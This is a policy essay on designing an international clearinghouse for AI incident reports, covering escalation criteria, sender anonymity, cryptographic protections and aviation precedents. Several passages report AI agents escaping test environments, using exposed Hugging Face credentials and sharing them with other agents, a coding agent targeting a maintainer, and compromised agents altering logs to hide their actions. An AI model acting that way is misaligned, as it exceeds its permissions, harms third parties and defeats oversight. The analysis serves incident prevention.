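The question attached to the notice could have helped more. OpenAI took its first containment measures only on 20 July, and a search on 15 July might have brought them forward by several days. OpenAI's timeline shows that on 10 July one agent had already tested 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with other agents. If Hugging Face already knew which credentials the intruder had used, the clearinghouse could have circulated hashes of them for labs to compare with their logs. However, Hugging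 Face would have lost its anonymity, because the labs would have needed to know whose credentials to look for.

OpenAI might also have ignored the question. It did not make the connection from Hugging Face's public post, but only after an internal alert three days later. A request that requires an answer within 48 hours is harder to overlook than a blog post, though how much harder is unknown.

### Reports that a grading system would miss

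Grading errors are easy to overlook because a report that the staff mark as minor goes no further. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied a similar decision in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for judging whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents.

Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause (criterion 1) and whether the incident falls into an excluded area such as military use (criterion 2). They escalate at once if an AI system helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole a model's weights, or if the developer lost control (criterion 3). Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that waiting for proof of harm in such cases would leave too little time to intervene, and that no single party can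 see the whole path from the event to the harm.

For other incidents, assessors look for earlier ones with the same root cause (4) and rate the harm on a five-level scale, where the top two levels count as severe (5). They ask whether containing the incident needs international coordination (6) and whether permanent damage in one country affects others (7). The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere (8). Assessors then classify each incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". "Alert" means that sharing information or offering help is enough.

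| Incident | Result | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users make sexualized deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe only when assessors group the cases |
| AI agent platform Moltbook leaves a database exposed | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe only when assessors group the cases |
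| Coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmation that AI played a part |
| Israeli forces reportedly use AI to pick targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard | AI could have given warning but was not a cause |
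| Russian military intelligence runs an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |
| Russian-linked websites plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |

The system worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. Of the three incidents it discarded, the ricin plot should worry a clearinghouse most. Help with such a weapon is one of the conditions for immediate escalation, but the question about cause comes earlier, and the assessment ended there because AI's role was in doubt. Early reports often leave AI's role uncertain, so a clearinghouse could keep such cases open for a few weeks instead of discarding them. Other labs could also learn from the school shooting about when to call the police, even though no model caused the attack.

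The deepfakes and the psychological harm were nearly missed for a different reason, which is that no single image or conversation would have reached the threshold. Grok's users were producing about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. The paper is not entirely consistent about how the cases scored when grouped, because it also states that neither incident reached the fourth level in any one category of harm. The result seems to depend partly on the assessors' judgement. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and ten incidents are too few to estimate an error rate.

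California's rules treat the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A clearinghouse therefore cannot rely on legal reporting duties to learn of such incidents.

The imagined report of 14 July best fits the criterion of loss of control by the developer. But Hugging Face could see only a break-in, and the evidence that a developer had lost control was in OpenAI's logs. The report would probably have led to an alert on 14 July and an escalation on 20 July. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry": almost no one but developers can see the early signs of most AI incidents, and developers have the least reason to report them.

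### Why capability warnings are the hardest to send

The sensitive part of most reports is the sender's identity, but in a capability warning it is often the content. If a lab reports that its newest model can find and exploit flaws in power-grid software without help, its rivals learn that the goal is achievable and worth paying for, even if the report doesn't name the lab.

The lab could send only the claim and withhold the evidence, but rivals would still learn from the claim what is possible. They would also have to take the lab's word for it, and a lab in Beijing has little reason to believe an American company about evidence it cannot see.

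The design by O'Brien and colleagues avoids the difficulty by keeping rivals out. They argue that defenders can prepare in time only if hostile actors do not yet know about a dangerous ability or cannot get a model that has it. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers midway through training that its model is far better at attacking critical infrastructure. The government coordinator alerts the cyber defence agency, and officials and the company use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, an adversary of the United States builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect. A clearinghouse that served both the United States and China could send such a report to the adversary's own labs.

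The warning could still help if rivals would need a long time to catch up. Suppose a lab discovers a dangerous ability *R* days before it plans to release the model. An immediate warning lets defenders abroad start work *R* days earlier than they would at release, but rivals also reach the same ability *s* days sooner. The time defenders have before a rival model catches up therefore changes by *R* − *s* days. If the release is 60 days away, defenders gain 40 days when the warning saves rivals 20, but lose 30 when it reveals a technique that saves rivals 90. Nobody can measure *s* in advance, and the lab will tend to assume it is large.

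Even close allies find it hard to separate safety information from capability information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell a wider network of such institutes. It sorts information into "No Brainers", a "Gray Area" and a "High Trust" tier, which the two institutes would probably not benefit from sharing with the network.

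*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of joint work between rivals: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, expose other secrets, or give someone an opening for sabotage. The paper concludes that shared protocols and research on verification (checking claims about AI systems) are comparatively suitable for cooperation, while shared infrastructure and evaluations (tests of what models can do) are harder to cooperate on.

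Common standards for incident reports count as protocols, so the forms and definitions that a clearinghouse needs are among the easier things to agree on. Capability warnings usually come from evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also improve a rival's model, and that a good test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of cyber-attack skills may also require secret knowledge of the systems under attack. The paper makes these judgements about joint research and does not weigh the risks against the benefits, but the same risks apply to a warning that includes test results.

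Rivals have sometimes managed to share the protective part of a dangerous technology. Bucknall and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Whoever writes a capability warning could try to do the same by telling defenders what to do without describing what the model did. "Expect widely available models to attack this type of industrial controller within three months, and repair those connected to the internet first" would be useful to a power company in either country. The warning would still give a rival lab a hint, but it wouldn't reveal the method or any test scores.

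This works only when there is something to repair. If a lab learned that its models were greatly speeding up its own research, it would have no advice on repairs to send with the news. A rival could respond by slowing down, but it would more likely hurry.

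## Can a report stay anonymous when so few labs could have sent it?

NASA removes the names from the safety reports that pilots send it, which makes each pilot hard to identify among thousands of colleagues. A clearinghouse for frontier AI would have at most seventeen possible senders, so removing the name would often do little to conceal who sent a report.

### The arithmetic of a small group

Suppose twelve labs join and each is equally likely to have sent any given report. Twelve would be a good turnout, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts only twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy. A reader would need log₂(12), or about 3.6, bits of information to identify the sender. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half the candidates, so four well-chosen questions are always enough.

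A detail that fits half the labs gives one bit of information about who sent the report. A report might show that its sender is American, trains models on hacking tasks and has a strong unreleased model. If these details are independent and each fits half of the 12 labs, they leave 12 × (½)³ = 1.5 candidates on average. The sender always fits its own report, so the true average is slightly higher. If each detail fits exactly six labs including the sender, about two candidates remain on average, and the sender is the only one roughly a quarter of the time.

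Some labs will report more often than others, which makes the sender easier to guess. If one lab sends as many reports as the other eleven combined, guessing that lab will be right half the time, even without reading the report. If the report contains a detail that fits only this lab and five others, the chance that this lab sent it rises to about 69%, or ½ ÷ (½ + 5/22). So the lab that reports most often is the easiest to identify, and rivals will also suspect it of accidents that happened elsewhere. Public records may tilt suspicion towards American companies in the same way. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that their systems account for most of the cases in one large incident database.

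A single news story can do more to identify the sender than several details in the notice. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab has shut down a computing cluster, and this makes the lab twenty times as likely as any other to have sent a notice about a cluster failure. The probability that this lab sent it rises from 8% to 65% (20/31). The story may also appear weeks after the notice, when the clearinghouse can no longer change the wording.

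### What gives a sender away

People in the industry would immediately recognize some clues about which lab sent a report. Rewording the report can hide these clues, but it also removes information that the other labs could have used.

| Clue in the report | What it reveals | Safer wording | What receivers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a training run | Only a few labs have a cluster that large | "A large training run" | Whether the problem appears only at great scale |
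| An unusual model architecture | The lab known for that design | "A language model" | Whether their own design has the same weakness |
| Transcript of an agent's reasoning | The model family | An analyst's summary | Exact phrases to search for in their own logs |
| Date of an outage | Any lab whose service failed that day | "In the past three months" | The order of events |
| Chinese or English text in the logs | Probably the country | A fresh notice in both languages | Nuances of the original |

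Transcripts put a lab's anonymity at risk because a model's writing style can identify the model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A simple classifier trained on some of the answers named the source of the others 81% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. After the researchers had the answers fully paraphrased and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation, the classifier still got 56% right. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that a classifier picked the right one of five chat systems 97% of the time, and 89% of the time when the words were shuffled.

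A real incident would probably be harder to trace than these figures suggest. The classifier chose among models it had been trained on, and Modarres and colleagues found that it did much worse on tightly constrained writing tasks. An agent's terse notes on a command line might reveal less about which model wrote them than an essay would. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that fingerprints can survive rewriting and translation but depend on the prompt and the model's settings. Outsiders also couldn't train a classifier on a lab's unreleased model, though that model may well write like released models in the same family.

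The clearinghouse should still keep transcripts out of its notices and ask labs not to draft reports with their own models. Employees also have recognizable writing styles. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) presents an AI agent that tries to infer who wrote a news article and then suggests wording that is harder to trace. Staff could run a similar tool on each notice before sending it.

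Legal filings can also give clues to which lab sent a report. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The reporting form covers the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The public cannot request these filings, but the state may pass them to the federal government, where an official who also had the clearinghouse's notice could match the two. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies must also report the chain of events and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

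For now there may be few filings to match. *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds that nearly all the recent cases of AI misbehaviour it examines appear to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the legal question open. One reason is that the law's provision on deceptive models doesn't apply to tests designed to bring out deception.

The hardest clues to remove are those that only one reader will recognize. In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face described an attack with more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted the company that day without realizing that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the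 intruder had used them, and OpenAI then realized that its agents were the intruder. An analyst checking the original notice for identifying details could hardly have predicted that these credentials would reveal the connection to OpenAI.

### Making reports vaguer, later or fewer

One remedy is to require every notice to fit at least *k* labs, a rule privacy researchers call k-anonymity. With *k* = 4, analysts would make a notice vaguer until at least four of the twelve labs could plausibly have sent it. A reader who considered those four equally likely would have a one-in-four chance of guessing the sender.

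The rule can fail even when the analysts count correctly. If all four labs are Chinese, the US government learns which country the report came from, which may be all it wanted to know. Requiring at least two labs from each country would prevent this, but some reports could then never go out. Updates can also reveal the sender. If a notice in March fits labs A, B, C and D, and an update in May fits D, E, F and G, anyone who can connect the two knows that D sent both. An update therefore has to fit the same labs as the original notice, even if that means withholding new facts that would help other readers.

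Standard forms make the counting easier. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what reports about compromised AI agents should contain. They recommend avoiding free text and using categories broad enough for each to hold enough reports, and they warn that rare combinations can identify a case. A form with five causes, five types of harm and four types of model has 100 combinations. Even that form would be too detailed for a clearinghouse that received forty reports a year, because at least sixty combinations would be empty and many others would hold a single report.

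Delaying a notice makes it harder to match to events in the news. The clearinghouse could also hold reports and release them in batches, so that readers cannot link a notice to a particular week. But if two reports arrived each month and the staff released five at a time, the earliest report in each batch would wait about two months. That wait is tolerable for advice on designing safer tests, but it would have made a warning useless in July 2026, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days after it ended.

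Analysts could instead merge similar reports into one notice, such as "At least three labs have found test agents reaching the internet." This would hide each sender among several and show readers that the problem is common. But the notice would leave out the cause of each incident. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents, for example, got out in different ways, and a lab would need to look in a different place for each route.

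Merging also creates a way to spy on competitors. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the release rules could send crafted reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. Suppose the clearinghouse issues a notice only after three labs report the same flaw. Two labs working together could each send an invented report about a flaw they suspect a rival has. If a notice appears, they know that a third lab has reported it.

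Rules meant to encourage reporting can also weaken anonymity. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it, which would stop others from benefiting without contributing. They also propose anonymized reporting to protect developers' reputations. Doing both is hard with twelve members, because the clearinghouse would have to track who contributed, and labs might notice when a rival began to receive notices. Sending every notice to every member would reveal less but would allow some free-riding.

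### Trusting the intermediary with less

With all these remedies, the clearinghouse still holds the sender's name, which a hacker might steal or a court might order it to disclose. Cryptography can reduce the amount of sensitive information the staff have to protect.

In a group signature scheme, each lab signs with its own secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the group's single public key. A valid signature proves that some member signed the report without showing which one. Most schemes also give a manager a key that can reveal the signer if someone abuses the system. The signature hides only the signer's name, so a telltale detail in the report or the internet address it came from could still identify the lab.

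Private set intersection lets organizations find the items their lists have in common without showing one another the rest. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a version in which one party learns the shared items and the other learns only the length of the first party's list. A stricter version reveals only the number of shared items. Labs could use either version to discover that they had seen the same attack.

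The technique would have suited the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face could have listed the credentials the intruder used, and OpenAI could have listed those in its agents' logs. A comparison on 14 July might have shown OpenAI the overlap six days before it discovered the connection by asking. Labs with no match would have learned nothing about whose credentials were involved. Hashes, which are codes computed from data, offer weaker protection when there are few possible inputs. An attacker can hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion older (IPv4) internet addresses, for example, and look up which one matches.

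OpenAI would still have had to extract the credentials from its logs, and on 14 July it had no particular reason to do so. The method also finds only exact matches, so it cannot reveal that two labs' agents escaped in similar ways. A dishonest participant can also fill its list with guesses to find out what others hold. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) points out that when several parties want to find what they all have in common, comparing lists in pairs reveals more than comparing them all at once.

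Secret sharing divides the sender's identity among several custodians so that no single one can reveal it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a standard method in 1979. Suppose the twelve labs are numbered 1 to 12 and lab 5 sends a report. The calculation is modulo 13, so the count returns to 0 after 12. The lab's computer picks a random number from 0 to 12, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line, f(x) = 5 + 3x. Each custodian receives one point on the line.

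| Custodian | x | 5 + 3x | Share (modulo 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Chinese | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Swiss | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Any two points determine the line, and the identity is its value at x = 0. If the American and Chinese custodians combine their shares, they find a slope of 11 − 8 = 3 and an identity of 8 − 3 = 5. The American and Swiss shares differ by 1 − 8 = −7, which is 6 modulo 13. These shares are two steps apart, so the slope is again 3 and the identity 5. The Chinese and Swiss shares are one step apart and differ by 1 − 11 = −10, which is 3 modulo 13, so the slope is 3 and the identity is 11 − 2 × 3 = 5.

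A custodian acting alone learns nothing about which lab sent the report. The American custodian knows only that the lab's number and the slope add up to 8 modulo 13. Lab 5 with a slope of 3 fits, and so does lab 12 with a slope of 9, because 12 + 9 is 21, which equals 8 modulo 13. Every lab has exactly one slope that fits, and the computer chose the slope at random, so all twelve labs remain equally likely.

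The arrangement protects the sender only if no two custodians work together. A lab could also cheat by entering a rival's number instead of its own, so the designers would need to add a proof that the shared number belongs to the lab that signed the report. This is possible, but it would give labs in both countries more to inspect and trust.

### False and planted reports

The better a system hides senders, the easier it is to lie through it. A lab could invent a flaw to waste its rivals' time, or describe a real accident so that it seemed to be a competitor's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use false reports to distract regulators from real incidents, and that AI agents are becoming better at writing convincing ones. It suggests tying reports to verified identities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says that anonymous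 reports may be less reliable and that investigators may be unable to follow them up. In the industries it examines, most compulsory systems for companies are open or confidential rather than anonymous.

The clearinghouse should require more proof for a notice that calls for more drastic action. If a false notice led eleven other labs to search their records, as Anthropic did, each would waste about a day, and some might find a real problem anyway. A false warning that persuaded a lab to postpone a major training run would do far more harm.

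A group signature keeps outsiders from posing as labs, but a member lab can still lie. To check a report, analysts could question the sender through an encrypted mailbox identified by a case number instead of a name. If they needed evidence from logs, a separate team of two or three people could examine the logs and give the analysts only a grade, such as "confirmed from original records" or "plausible but unchecked". The team would have to be cautious even with genuine logs, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that compromised agents may alter them to hide what they did. They also point out that attackers could exploit AI software used to analyse reports, for instance by making it disclose confidential material.

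Safety findings are easier to check, because an independent tester can try to reproduce the result without knowing who first obtained it. For an attack that several labs may have seen, private set intersection can provide some confirmation. If a report was deliberately fabricated, two custodians could combine their shares to identify the lab. The rules would need to exempt honest mistakes, or labs would report nothing until they were certain.

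### Which messages can be anonymous

Nobody can trace an anonymous report to its sender. With a confidential report, someone knows the sender and promises not to tell. The clearinghouse could honestly offer anonymity for many safety findings, because they apply to several labs, can usually wait to be released in a batch, and can be tested by other people. A finding that depends on one lab's unusual architecture is an exception, because it could identify the lab.

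Some near misses would be easier to keep anonymous than others. Analysts could wait a few months and then merge an ordinary case, such as an agent reaching the internet through a misconfigured test, with others like it. The first escape of an unusually capable model would be much harder to disguise, and other labs would want to hear about it immediately.

A report of a serious incident can usually be confidential but not anonymous. Victims, police and regulators may already know who was responsible, and the news may come out within days. Capability warnings have the same problem. If only three labs could have built a model with that capability, a reader needs just 1.6 bits of information to identify the sender, and delaying the warning would defeat its purpose. In such cases a lab could give full details to a few trusted people and much less to the wider group. *What Should Frontier AI Developers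 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a similar division for models that companies use internally, with fuller reports going privately to regulators or independent evaluators.

When a sender reviews the wording of a notice, the clearinghouse could also tell it roughly how many labs the description fits. If the estimate is two, the sender could ask for vaguer wording, wait, or decide that the warning is worth the risk of being recognized.

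## What does aviation show about sharing accident findings across borders?

When an airliner crashes abroad, the first message to other governments openly gives the aircraft's registration, its operator and the number of dead. Rival states have still exchanged accident findings for decades, under a treaty that sets out who takes part in an investigation and what they may do with the evidence. For mistakes that don't cause a crash, American aviation has a separate system that withholds names.

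### Who investigates, and who may watch

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, maintains the rules on accident investigation under a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. The current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), makes the country where the accident happened responsible for the investigation, which it may delegate. Other countries may take part based on their connection to the aircraft. The last column of the table below applies the rules to a Chinese airliner that crashed in 2022.

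| Role | Which country | Flight MU5735 |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Where the accident happened | China |
| State of registry | Whose register lists the aircraft | China |
| State of the operator | Where the airline has its main place of business | China |
| State of design | Home of the company responsible for the design | United States |
| State of manufacture | Home of the company that assembled the aircraft | United States |

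Each of these countries may send an accredited representative, normally an official of its own investigation agency, and technical advisers. The representative works under the lead investigator's control but has broad rights to visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, help read out the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, representatives must hand over any relevant information they have, and may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating state's consent. They may still report to their own governments so that officials can act on a danger. A country that lost citizens in the crash has a smaller role. It may send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts that investigators have cleared for release.

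These rights don't depend on relations between the governments. American investigators may take part when a Boeing crashes in China, even during a trade war. A similar rule for AI would entitle a developer's country to take part in the investigation whenever the developer's model did serious damage abroad.

The investigating state must notify the other countries involved as quickly as possible, even if some details are missing. For all but the smallest aircraft, it sends them and ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should be public within twelve months if possible, and if it is late, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Before publication, the countries involved normally get 30 days to comment on a draft. The investigators either work the comments into the report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach them to it. If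 American and Chinese experts disagreed about the cause of an AI accident, one side's comments could likewise be attached to the other's report.

An investigation under Annex 13 has the sole purpose of preventing accidents and must be separate from any proceedings over blame. Investigators may not release cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details or their own draft analysis for other uses unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. If someone wants a record for a court case, the authority must first determine that the court cannot establish an important fact without it. Cockpit audio may not be released to the public at all. These restrictions exist because people stop talking to investigators if they expect their words to be used in court.

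Annex 13 also recommends that investigators keep only copies of records where they can, and it requires states to refer anyone who wants a record to its original source. A clearinghouse could likewise keep only copies of a lab's logs and refer requests for them to the lab.

These rules developed slowly. ICAO adopted the first version in 1951, but it added provisions on voluntary incident reporting and a non-punitive environment only in 2001, and a requirement for an independent investigating authority in 2016. Enforcement is also weak. A country that cannot follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO has no inspectors who could take over a stalled investigation.

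### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. South Korea, where the aircraft was registered, could not obtain the evidence that Soviet forces held, and ICAO took the unusual step of opening its own fact-finding investigation.

ICAO completed its first report that December without the flight recorders. Soviet divers had found them in the autumn, but Moscow kept this secret. The South China Morning Post recounts that a Soviet military memoir later included a boast about hiding them "where even our children won't be able to find them". That boast led officials working for Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, to the recorders in 1992. Yeltsin released secret Soviet reports about them in October and handed the recorders to ICAO in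 January 1993.

ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) records that its governing council voted on 18 December 1992 to finish the investigation. ICAO assigned three staff members and a consultant. According to Oberg, an American writer on the Soviet space and military programmes, technicians at the French accident investigation bureau in Paris played the cockpit tape on 12 January. This meant that neither Moscow nor Washington had to rely on the other's laboratory.

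Both sides then contributed material that they would normally keep secret. ICAO lists a transcript of the Soviet fighters' radio messages to the ground, supplied by the US National Security Agency, and a US Navy report on the search at sea. ICAO (1993) described in an interim report how Russia provided documents and tapes, and how Canadian experts helped play back the tapes from Russia and Japan. The team could not meet the Soviet pilot, so it relied on published articles that covered its questions. Six governments, including those of Russia, the United States and South Korea, contributed money or help to ICAO.

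The final report, published in June 1993, concluded that the crew had flown for more than five hours without noticing that the autopilot was not following the planned route. Soviet commanders had assumed the airliner was an American reconnaissance aircraft and had not made every effort to identify it.

The case is an encouraging example of what a neutral body can do with evidence once it has it. Four people in Montreal combined American signals intelligence with Soviet military records, and each government could check the result against what it already knew. But ICAO had received nothing from Moscow for nine years, despite its neutrality. It got the recorders only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the new government had less reason to protect the old one's reputation. An AI safety clearinghouse could wait just as long for a lab's logs.

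An intermediary might still be able to recommend general precautions while evidence is missing, since these often require less evidence than a full explanation does. After the 1983 investigation, ICAO examined its rules on how military aircraft should intercept civil ones and amended several annexes, even though it didn't have the flight recorders.

### China Eastern MU5735

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from about 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. China's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), led the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) appointed a representative to it, with advisers from Boeing, the engine maker CFM and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

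The technical cooperation went well, considering the state of relations and China's pandemic restrictions. Chinese officials granted the Americans visas within eight days. China also trusted a rival's laboratory with the best evidence about its worst air disaster in decades. AIN's *Cockpit Voice Recorder from China Eastern 737 Sent to U.S* (2022) confirmed on 4 April that the voice recorder had reached the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, a post on an aviation blog, describes a 33-page report on the recorders by four NTSB engineers, with six CAAC staff taking part.

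Publishing the results has gone much less well.

| Date | Publisher | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | CAAC | A preliminary report, on the thirtieth day, that found the aircraft airworthy and the crew qualified but gave no cause |
| 20 March 2023 | CAAC | A brief statement that the investigation was continuing |
| 20 March 2024 | CAAC | An update reporting no anomalies |
| March 2025 | CAAC | No anniversary statement |
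| March 2026 | CAAC | No anniversary statement |
| 29 April to 1 May 2026 | NTSB | Flight data, the recorder report from July 2022 and emails between the two agencies |

The American documents supplied much of what China had left out. Regan reports for CNN that data show the fuel switches for both engines were shut off simultaneously before the dive. Chen and Broderick add in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash. According to AP, the data also suggest a struggle over the controls. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aggressive movements pointed to an intentional act. That is probably right, but flight data cannot show who moved the switches or why, and the NTSB has not issued a finding on the cause. China had apparently not published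 a final report by early December 2026.

A document that circulated on Chinese social media may explain the silence. In it, the CAAC purportedly answers a request for information by warning that an interim report could endanger national security and social stability.

Annex 13 offers little help when a report is badly overdue. Since November 2024, it has recommended letting another participating state ask for permission to publish the safety issues and treat 30 days without an answer as consent. But China could refuse, and no American request has become public.

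The NTSB published the records because of domestic law. A Chinese citizen had requested them in January 2026 under the US Freedom of Information Act. Under a US statute, the NTSB's duty of secrecy about a foreign investigation ends two years after the accident, even if there is no final report. Annex 13 has no such time limit and forbids a state to release flight recorder data without the investigating state's express consent. The release was good for the victims' families and others who wanted to know what happened, but a Chinese official would cite it if an American promised that a clearinghouse would keep a report secret.

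Other countries besides China also fall short. Searle writes in *The Safety Paradox* (2026) that only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's commitments. Searle, who directs safety at the airlines' trade association IATA, suspects that many states have lost the capacity to investigate because they so rarely have to. There was one accident for every 760,000 flights in 2025, down from one for every 268,703 in 2005.

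Political embarrassment is a separate problem, and ICAO has begun to address it. On 27 March 2026 ICAO adopted guidance for states whose conflict of interest could undermine confidence in an investigation. Such a state may hand the investigation to another country or invite ICAO or third countries to observe. These steps are optional, and the amendment takes effect in November 2028. Governments that regard their AI labs as national champions would have such a conflict in almost every serious case.

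### Why American pilots confess to NASA

Annex 13 mainly covers accidents and serious incidents. The best-known system for smaller mistakes grew out of one airline's failure to get a warning to a competitor. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about the danger but had no good way to tell TWA's.

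In 1975 the FAA started a reporting programme that promised pilots limited immunity. But the FAA also wrote the rules and suspended the licences of pilots who broke them, so a pilot who reported a mistake was admitting it to the agency that could punish him or her. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew a great deal about flying and had no power to punish anyone, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

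A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a NASA form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report for urgent hazards and may telephone the sender with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of the name. They also remove company names and make vague or delete dates, times and other details that could identify someone. The edited report can go into a public database. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but it alerts the FAA and others who can fix immediate dangers.

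The stamped strip is valuable because of the immunity rule, which has two parts. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence against the sender, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. And if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
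- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports since 1976. Many senders surely want to help other pilots, but they also get a waiver that protects them from penalties if the FAA finds out. Removing identifying details only makes reporting less risky, whereas the waiver gives the sender a reason to report even if no other airline ever shares reports in return. A rise in reports of one kind of mistake may therefore mean that it is becoming more common, or only that more pilots are worried about being caught.

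### How much of this carries over to AI

Aviation has several advantages that AI labs lack, and the most basic is that people notice when an aircraft crashes. China could not hide the crash of MU5735, even though it could withhold an explanation. A lab whose model escapes from a test may be the only party that knows. Even the victim may be unable to tell whose model was responsible, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

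Better monitoring could make AI failures more visible. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which draws lessons from aviation safety reporting and other fields, examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they are running. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari finds that they are ready only when the company running the model cooperates and its users are at most moderately skilled. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state-level operator. An airline cannot easily switch off a flight recorder to hide an accident, but a lab trying to hide one could control both the model and the logs.

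Aircraft makers also need the approval of foreign regulators. China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the United States did, and its airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023, so Boeing has a strong commercial reason to satisfy Chinese investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and nobody needs an American certificate to download a Chinese open-weight model. Ansari suggests that states could set up shared certification authorities and recognize one another's certificates. This would give regulators similar leverage over AI labs, but it is a lot to ask of two governments that have not yet published the rules for an incident hotline.

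The Chicago Convention, an aviation treaty, obliges its members to investigate certain accidents and to let other countries attend, whereas no agreement obliges the United States or China to investigate an AI accident. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) partly address this gap in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends a system for reporting harm from AI. They argue that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that such reports uncover, perhaps without new powers specific to AI. That is a good reason for a state or country to start collecting reports before it has a complete set of AI laws, but it does not help a lab in Hangzhou get information from one in San Francisco.

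These differences matter much more for Annex 13 than for NASA's system for pilots, which needs no treaty, foreign certificate or visible crash. NASA's system exists because the people who make a mistake are often the only ones who know about it, and a lab's near misses are similar. The TWA crash also resembles the events of 2026, when Anthropic found three break-ins in its own records after it learned of OpenAI's.

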